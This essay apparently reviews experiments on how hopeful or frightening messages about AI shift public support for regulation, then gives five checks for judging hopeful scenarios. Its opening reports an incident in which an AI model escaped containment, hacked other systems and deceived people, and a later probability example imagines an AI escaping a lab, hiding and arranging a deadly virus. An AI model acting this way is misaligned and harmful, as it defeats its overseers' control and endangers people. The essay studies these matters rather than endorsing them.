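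The first script asked people to worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies had said they were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, details came out about an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed environment, hacked others and used deception. The firm replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants hadn't heard of it and many were horrified, and the firm reports that talk of possible future disasters no longer sounded like scaremongering to them.

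The script that worked started with problems people already knew about, such as jobs and harm to children, and then told the story of the incident. It raised catastrophic risks only after that, and finished with specific rules, such as government testing and a way for companies to switch off their AI in a crisis. So it combined a threat with a remedy, like the most successful climate message in the Canadian experiment by Armbruster and colleagues.

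In the first round, people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, which makes the catastrophe part look less necessary. They doubted some of the remedies for other reasons. Conservatives accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, and some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or government to enforce them badly. A writer who wants readers to believe in a regulated future would probably have to address both complaints.

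This is weak evidence on its own. The firm does not state how many people took part or who paid, and it gives no scores. It also changed several things between the rounds. For example, it added an admission to the second script that the risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The real incident may well have made the difference, but testing that properly would mean playing both versions in the same week to people chosen at random.

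### Messages about AI's benefits

The firm also tested an optimistic script arguing against the safety measures. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, long life, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem.

A written message about AI and the environment did better. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short positive or negative one. The positive text was mostly about AI saving energy in buildings, and the negative one was about how much electricity AI uses. Half of the texts cited a scientist and half cited a news outlet, but the source made almost no difference. A Canadian research council funded the work.

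The positive text raised belief that AI would be good for the environment by about 21 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the negative text lowered it by about 29. The effects on policy views were much smaller. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by 5.4 points.

The positive text lowered that support by 4.2 points, from about 42 in the control group. The abstract lists this among the findings, but the drop wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). Only the version that cited a news outlet had a significant effect, a drop of 6 points (*p* = 0.034). That result came from a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-sided test would roughly double the *p*-value, taking it past the usual threshold of 0.05. There is better evidence that the positive text increased support for government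 subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling, which rose by 15 points, but the text was about energy use in buildings and so came close to advertising those systems.

People who read the negative text also became more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general and less inclined to use AI, while the positive text had no clear effect on either.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) offers limited evidence about which benefits of AI people find believable. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against a federal ban on state AI laws, and showed them unattributed quotations from well-known people. Of the respondents, 38% agreed with Sam Altman's statement that AI could speed up scientific progress, and 18% disagreed. They split almost evenly, 32% to 31%, on a statement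 by the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI perhaps the best thing civilisation has ever created and its development a moral duty. Pope Leo's call for developers to cultivate moral discernment had 60% agreement. The survey measured existing opinions and can't show whether any of the statements changed them.

### Willing to sign, and signing

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, report an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It ran in October and November 2024 and was partly funded by the Italian province of Bolzano. Participants read either a statement by an invented politician or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician said that AI and automation create jobs and raise productivity, and promised to promote both technologies. In the pessimistic one, the politician said that jobs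 disappear and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two.

Among people who read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign any of three petitions on the subject. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

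At the end of the survey, people could follow a link to Change.org, a public petition website, to sign the petition they had chosen. About 43% had said they were willing to sign, and about 3% of the whole sample signed. Of those signatures, 52% went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one.

Real signatures are rare and valuable in this research, but Battiston and colleagues couldn't link them to the statement each person had read. The signatures show which petition people preferred and how few people do what they say they will, but not whether hope or fear was more effective at getting people to sign. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their views on policy. Events in the meantime, including a US presidential election and the collapse of the German government, may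 have contributed, but an effect that fades this quickly isn't much use to a campaign that has to last for years.

### Hope about benefits and hope about remedies

People use the word "hopeful" for two different messages about AI. In one, AI brings benefits, such as curing cancer or saving energy. In the other, AI is dangerous but people have found a way to deal with the danger. The experiments suggest that these messages can push support for government action in opposite directions.

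| Hopeful message | Kind of hope | Effect on support for government action |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe, but there are promising ways to prevent it (Johanna) | Remedies | Raised support for a federal regulator |
| AI will create jobs and the government should promote it (Battiston and colleagues) | Benefits | Lowered the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 points |
| AI will help the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | Benefits | May have lowered support for environmental rules for AI companies, and raised support for a subsidy |

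One reason to expect this is that people who support a regulation usually believe that there is a problem and that the regulation would help solve it. A message about benefits makes the problem look smaller, and may make regulation look like an obstacle to those benefits. A message about remedies can make the solution look more likely to work without making the problem look smaller.

The results are more mixed than they look in the table. In the three-country experiment, the optimistic statement made people less likely to say that politicians should intervene, yet it raised support for redistribution, such as higher minimum wages, about as much as the pessimistic statement did. People may dislike intervention in general but still want particular government policies. A message about remedies can also reduce demand for action if it leaves readers thinking that somebody else is already dealing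 with the problem. The link between hopeful feelings and lower support for a pause may be an early sign of this effect.

The three experiments also differ in too many ways to compare fairly. One is about catastrophe, another about jobs and the third about energy, and each asks about a different kind of government action. Only the message about remedies contained a warning. To separate the two kinds of hope, researchers would have to tell one group about the danger alone, a second about the danger and a remedy, a third about the benefits alone, and a fourth about the benefits and how people overcame the danger. They would then have to ask all four groups the same question about the same law.

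The fourth version most resembles a full hopeful scenario. *AI 2040* has both a treaty and enormous wealth, whereas Amodei's essay is mostly about benefits. *AI 2040* may make readers want a treaty if they finish it thinking about the inspectors, or faster AI development if they finish it thinking about the citizen's dividend. None of these experiments used a complete scenario, so they don't show which reaction is more common.

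### Officials, engineers and risk analysts

Most of this research dates from 2024 or earlier, or covers risks much smaller than extinction, and the public has since become very worried. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. About a week later, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view. Another message can't raise support for standards much above 86%. It now matters more what influences the people who would write, apply or look for gaps in the standards, but there is almost no evidence about that.

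The main exception is a late 2021 experiment on lawmakers, run a year before ChatGPT came out. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, inviting them to an online seminar. Some emails told a story, for example about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information or only described the think tank. Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to click on a link or sign up for the seminar than those who received only the description. The stories did as well as the expert information.

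This is useful evidence that lawmakers respond to stories, even on a technical subject. But if 10 in every 100 legislators would have engaged anyway, a 30% increase brings that to only 13, and a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote. Staff may also have done some of the clicking. The experiment compared stories with facts and one framing of AI with another, but it didn't compare hope with fear, and neither story was about a problem that somebody had solved.

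A little evidence suggests that people who know the arguments well respond differently from newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then raised counterarguments and questions for about 35 more. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability of disaster afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who rated their own knowledge as expert, none gave a higher probability and two gave a lower one.

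A result of two people out of ten could easily be due to chance, and there was no control group. The speaker also helped write the study, and the audience had chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they disagreed. But it wouldn't be surprising if experts changed their views less, because they had probably heard most of the arguments before. If the same is true of risk analysts, then results from members of the public who are new to the subject are little evidence about them.

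Changing engineers' beliefs may not change what they do at work. An experiment in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* shows how that can happen. In it, 482 parents learned that unrestricted AI tools could weaken children's mathematical reasoning, and 511 others didn't. The information changed parents' beliefs and increased their support for restrictions on everybody, but it had almost no effect on how much they wanted the tools for their own children. One possible reason is that parents worry their child would fall behind classmates who keep using the tools.

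An engineer at an AI company could reason the same way, supporting a rule that slows every company while still working as fast as possible at their own. A frightening or hopeful scenario might then change only the engineer's vote. This is a guess based on a study of homework tools, but a company could test it by having its engineers read different scenarios and seeing which projects they ask to join.

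Risk analysts would need another kind of test, one that compares their plans. Nobody seems to have given one group of analysts a story in which an AI treaty holds and another group a story in which it collapses, asked both to draft a treaty, and then had independent inspectors judge which draft was better.

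## How can a reader tell a useful hopeful scenario from wishful thinking?

Nobody has tested whole scenarios on the people who plan for these risks, so readers mostly have to judge a hopeful scenario from its text. Five checks can help them find its weaknesses, though a scenario that passes all five may still never happen.

### Which parts are advice and which are predictions?

A hopeful scenario might include the sentence "In 2031 the health ministry opens forty laboratories, and by 2034 it notices new outbreaks within a week." The first half may be something the writer wants the ministry to do, and the second half predicts what would happen if it did. A critic can reject either half and accept the other.

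A writer who mixes recommendations with predictions can evade criticism of both, perhaps without noticing. If one critic objects that no government would take a certain step, the writer can call it a recommendation, and if another objects that no government should, the writer can call it realistic. A reader can guard against this by marking each event in the text as advice, a predicted result of the advice, or an assumption. *AI 2040* explains the distinction at the start, but some readers were still unsure which events its authors wanted.

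The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* avoids the problem by leaving new UK government policy out of its five scenarios, which combine six major uncertainties about AI. Officials can then add a policy to each scenario and ask what it would change. This design works well for testing policies, but it can't show how a government brings about a good outcome, which is the purpose of many hopeful scenarios.

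Clear labels don't make the content any better, of course. "Governments should end all disease by 2035" is obviously a recommendation, and it's useless.

### Scenario scrutiny

The most demanding check is to write the policy out as a story. The AI Futures Project developed this procedure while preparing *AI 2040* and describes it in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*.

1. Choose a policy and try to write a plausible, concrete story in which it makes the world better.
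2. After each event, ask what happens next.
3. Ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every government, company and person has already done whatever serves them best, given what the others are doing.
4. Change an assumption and see whether the story survives. For example, the technical problem might be much harder than expected, or the head of the leading company might secretly want to be a dictator.

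If the writer can't write a plausible story in which the policy solves the hard problems, the policy is probably flawed. Even a one-page story is better than none.

Many proposals sound good only while they stay abstract. Hardly anybody objects to democratic, multinational development of advanced AI, but a writer describing its first year must decide which countries get a vote and what a powerful country does when it is outvoted. Another example is retraining, which has helped when machines took over some jobs and created others. In a scenario where AI does all office work, the retrained workers move into manual jobs, the AI goes on to improve robots, and soon there are no jobs left to retrain for.

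The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern on the goal of beating China to human-level AI. If the United States wins and China is a year behind, the United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology, or just enjoy a year of fast growth. Someone who can't say which it would do doesn't yet know what winning the race is meant to achieve.

The procedure changed the group's own plan. They had wanted the United States and China to pause before AI could do the work of the best programmers, but realised that much of the equipment for checking compliance didn't exist yet. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to build it. This is a good example of a scenario improving a plan, although it comes from the people who recommend the method.

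Authors rarely do this to their own proposals. The AI Futures Project suggests this is because they might find problems they would rather not know about. Doing it to a rival's proposal takes a lot of work and wins few arguments. Larsen adds that many plans stay abstract so that they fit many possible futures. Authors may also be unable to see the problems. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025), in *When deciding creates overconfidence*, show that people distort information while they are still making up their minds, which leaves them overconfident. An author who has leaned towards a policy for years has had a long time to distort information about it.

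One commenter on the blog post points out that the equilibrium question is weak where leaders act out of pride or on a whim, and cites Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always follow their interests, but wants the story to explain why when they don't. That seems right, as long as the writer doesn't use whims only to rescue the plan, since a president who might sign a treaty out of vanity might also withdraw from it for the same reason.

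Small policies should be tested more gently. A law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause would do little in a scenario where two companies are racing and one has just built an AI it can't trust, but supporters can fairly reply that the law was never meant to solve that problem. The AI Futures Project suggests looking for a scenario in which the law does matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to contrive events to reach it.

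A scenario that passes has only met a minimum requirement. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a firm without one, but having one isn't enough to win the contract. Writing out many details can also make writers more confident while they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. Outside reviewers are more likely to notice those parts.

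### Counting what has to go right

A reader can next list the steps that must all happen for the good ending, estimate the chance of each, and, if the steps are independent, multiply those chances to get the chance that all of them happen. The result is usually lower than people expect.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
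| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

For a ten-step plan to have even odds of success, each step needs about a 93% chance of succeeding. That is hard to reach when the steps depend on government decisions, and harder still when they depend on elections.

The main objection to this arithmetic is that steps are often correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the great powers are getting on well, in which case each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of success. Otherwise each has a 65% chance. The average chance for each step is still 80%, but the plan's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.65^10, or about 31%, nearly three times the figure for independent steps. Almost all of that 31% comes from the case where the great powers are getting on well. The plan therefore depends mostly on good relations between them, and a reader should want to know what the writer would do to improve those relations.

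A reader can allow for this by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. This can lower an estimate as well as raise it. For example, a successful safety programme might make the danger look smaller, which may make it easier for a finance minister to cut the next stage.

The number of steps also depends on how the reader divides the story. A hostile critic can split almost any plan into thirty steps, give each a seemingly generous 90% chance, and conclude that the plan has a 4% chance of success. The reader should count only the steps the plan needs. If there are two independent ways to complete a step, each with a 60% chance of working, the step has an 84% chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

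A low result also doesn't mean people should give up, because the alternatives may be worse. Kokotajlo recommends Plan A for this reason, although he compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published.

Whether this reasoning works depends on how a failed attempt changes the odds. Suppose the world has a 40% chance of a good outcome if nobody tries the plan and a 90% chance if the plan succeeds. The plan has an 11% chance of succeeding. If failure leaves the original 40% unchanged, trying raises the overall chance to about 45.5%. If failure lowers it to 30%, for instance by damaging relations between the countries involved, trying gives only about 36.6%, so the plan is not worth trying. Many hopeful scenarios describe success in detail without explaining what happens to everyone if the plan fails partway through.

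The same arithmetic applies to stories of catastrophe. Suppose an AI escapes from a laboratory, hides for months, earns money, pays people to make a virus, releases it in every large city, and kills everyone. If each of these six steps has an 80% chance, the whole story has a 26% chance. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than that can argue that there are many other routes to it, and may be right, but a hopeful writer can make the same argument about good outcomes. Extra detail makes both kinds of story more convincing but less probable, so readers need the arithmetic most for the stories they already believe.

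### Assuming that the plan failed

People often keep their doubts about a plan to themselves. McDermott (2023) describes a class where the psychologist Gary Klein had the audience look over the day's agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events and explained them away. The silence was part of the lesson, because Klein was teaching a technique for getting people to voice such doubts.

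In a pre-mortem, a team hears the plan, and the leader then tells them to imagine that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down alone every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to strengthen the plan. People can point out weaknesses without seeming disloyal because everyone is already assuming the plan failed.

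The evidence usually cited for the premortem is an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). Collins, in *The premortem*, explains that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. But Klein's 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review* makes the much stronger claim that the exercise improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%.

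*Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide from EFCOG, an association of US Department of Energy contractors, later repeated the error. It cites Klein's article for the claim that premortems increase the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

Later experiments tested the pre-mortem more directly. Collins reports that Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak. The pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. There was no clear difference between imagining success and doing the unrelated task. This is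 mildly reassuring for people who write hopeful scenarios, but the groups were very small.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and these experiments didn't compare the students' confidence with how the plans turned out. A study by Gallop and Bischoff comes closer to measuring judgement. They put 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics then scored the results. Teams that did a pre-mortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that did ordinary brainstorming, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding "black swans" (unprecedented, potentially catastrophic risks) that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation on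 this work, Gallop reports that the pre-mortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

Pre-mortems are quick. EFCOG reviewed 39 of them at the Savannah River nuclear site, which took about three hours each and produced 32 risks on average. Of the 425 risks that projects went on to register, teams had found 74% in the pre-mortem and the rest in later reviews. Because the pre-mortem came first, the 74% includes every obvious risk that any other method would also have found, so it doesn't show that the pre-mortem was the better method.

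People doing a pre-mortem may also list the wrong reasons for failure or do nothing about the right ones. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who predicted sports results or pursued their own goals. The pre-mortem reduced their overconfidence, but they blamed their imagined failures on things like the weather and bad luck instead of their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than people who hadn't done one to try to improve their results. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams listed almost 18 reasons each why their video games might fail. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complicated, yet few teams simplified them.

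An earlier study of a related remedy found that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat this result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and couldn't.

Readers can do a pre-mortem on somebody else's scenario by stopping before the end, assuming that everything went wrong, and listing reasons why. At least two of the reasons should be mistakes by the plan's own supporters, to counter the habit of blaming outside events. Readers can then check whether the scenario addresses each reason. Mental contrasting also makes people think about obstacles, but it is meant to get them to act, whereas a pre-mortem is meant to change the plan.

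### Who gains if people believe it?

A picture of the future can attract money and influence long before anyone finds out whether it was right. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reviews research on how this happens. One study it discusses, by Bareis and Katzenbach, examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and therefore in need of political leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises lock governments in, because they then have to fulfil the promises and show returns on their investments. An official who has spent a billion on AI for hospitals has a strong reason to keep promising that it will transform them, and to oppose a rule that might leave the money wasted.

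This is plausible, but policy documents show how governments justify their spending, not how much they would have spent without the vision. A government might decide to support an industry for ordinary economic reasons and add the vision afterwards.

Oldenburg and Papyshev then compare three texts about AI. The first is the investor Marc Andreessen's "techno-optimist" manifesto. The second is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt or strictly control the most advanced AI. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI already does to marginalised people. The last column of the table, on who would benefit, is an inference that goes beyond their comparison.

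| Text | The better future | The obstacle | Who would gain if people believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen (2023) | Technology and free markets bring abundance | Regulation, fear and stagnation | Technology companies and their investors |
| MIRI (2025) | Humanity survives because governments act together | AI developers who don't take the danger seriously | Safety researchers, regulators and the groups that advise them |
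| DAIR (2022) | Communities shape technology and can refuse harmful systems | Unequal power | Those communities and the researchers who work with them |

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat the future as more fixed than it is, which leaves governments with fewer options to consider. Their examples only partly support this, because MIRI wants an "off switch", which would be pointless if nobody could stop AI, and DAIR says that people can reject AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose one text for each camp, so other members might tell quite different stories.

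A reader can ask who gains from a scenario, starting with companies, because they have the most money at stake. A company that sells AI benefits from a story in which AI cures cancer as long as nobody slows it down. It can also benefit from a frightening story, if the lesson is that only careful companies like itself should be allowed to build AI.

Campaign groups have interests too. A group that warns about AI may get more donations and invitations when disaster seems close, and a treaty would create jobs for people who know how to inspect data centres. Alexander mentions in his Astral Codex Ten article that he recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology that Plan A needs. The grants are sensible if the plan is good, but they will also give those organisations a reason to want people to keep believing in the plan, whether or not it still makes sense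 in five years.

A story can be true even if its writer benefits from it. Companies that make smoke alarms benefit when people worry about fires, but fires are a real danger. An interest is mainly a reason to check a claim more carefully, especially if outsiders can't test it. Agreement between opponents is useful evidence because their interests conflict. If an AI company and a group that wants to shut it down both say that inspectors could count the company's chips, the claim is much easier to believe than if only one of them says so.

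### All five checks on one scenario

Suppose a drug company publishes the following story in its annual report. The story and all the numbers in this example are invented.

*In 2028, AI begins to design new kinds of antibiotics. Governments agree in 2030 to pay a fixed yearly fee for each new drug, however little of it hospitals use. Six new drugs are on sale by 2034. Farmers stop giving antibiotics to healthy animals, and doctors save the new drugs for patients whom the old ones can't help. By 2040, deaths from drug-resistant infections have fallen by 90%.*

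The fee looks like advice and the six drugs look like a prediction. The sentence about farmers could be either, and the company should say which. If it's advice, somebody has to tell the farmers to stop, and if it's a prediction, the farmers need a reason to stop.

Writing the story out shows that farmers don't have a reason to give up antibiotics. A farmer who does may lose more animals than a neighbour who doesn't, so the story needs a ban or compensation. Similarly, each government would prefer the others to pay the fee for drugs that all of them can buy. The fee does give a company little reason to push doctors to overuse the drug, because the company earns the same however much it sells.

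The ending needs at least five things to go right. A reader might give the AI an 80% chance of finding good candidates, the drugs a 60% chance of getting through trials in time, and enough governments a 50% chance of paying. If those succeed, the farmers might have a 40% chance of stopping and the doctors a 60% chance of holding back. The chance of all five happening is then about 6%. If governments that pay for the drugs also try harder to protect them on farms, the farmers' chance might rise to 70%, and the overall chance to about 10%. The fee could still be worth paying at those odds, because a few new antibiotics would save lives even if farmers changed nothing. A rival story in which routine surgery becomes too dangerous by 2040 would need the same step-by-step estimate, starting with the chance that every new drug fails.

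If deaths have risen by 2040, the six drugs may have worked in such similar ways that bacteria resistant to one soon resisted them all. Governments may have cancelled the fee in a recession, or poor countries may never have got the drugs. The company itself may also have bred resistance by selling a version for chickens.

That last possibility is hard to ignore because the company would collect the yearly fee for drugs that hospitals hardly use, and it might lose sales if farms used fewer antibiotics. The story describes the fee precisely but is vague about the farms. A group that campaigns against factory farming might publish the opposite version, with a detailed ban on farm antibiotics and one hopeful sentence about who pays for new drugs.

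The story is mostly wishful thinking built around one good idea. To make it useful, the company could propose that governments pay the fee only for drugs that nobody sells for use in animals, and that they sign ten-year contracts so that one recession can't end the scheme. It should also replace the 90% with a range and say how many deaths the drugs would prevent if the farmers never change their practices.
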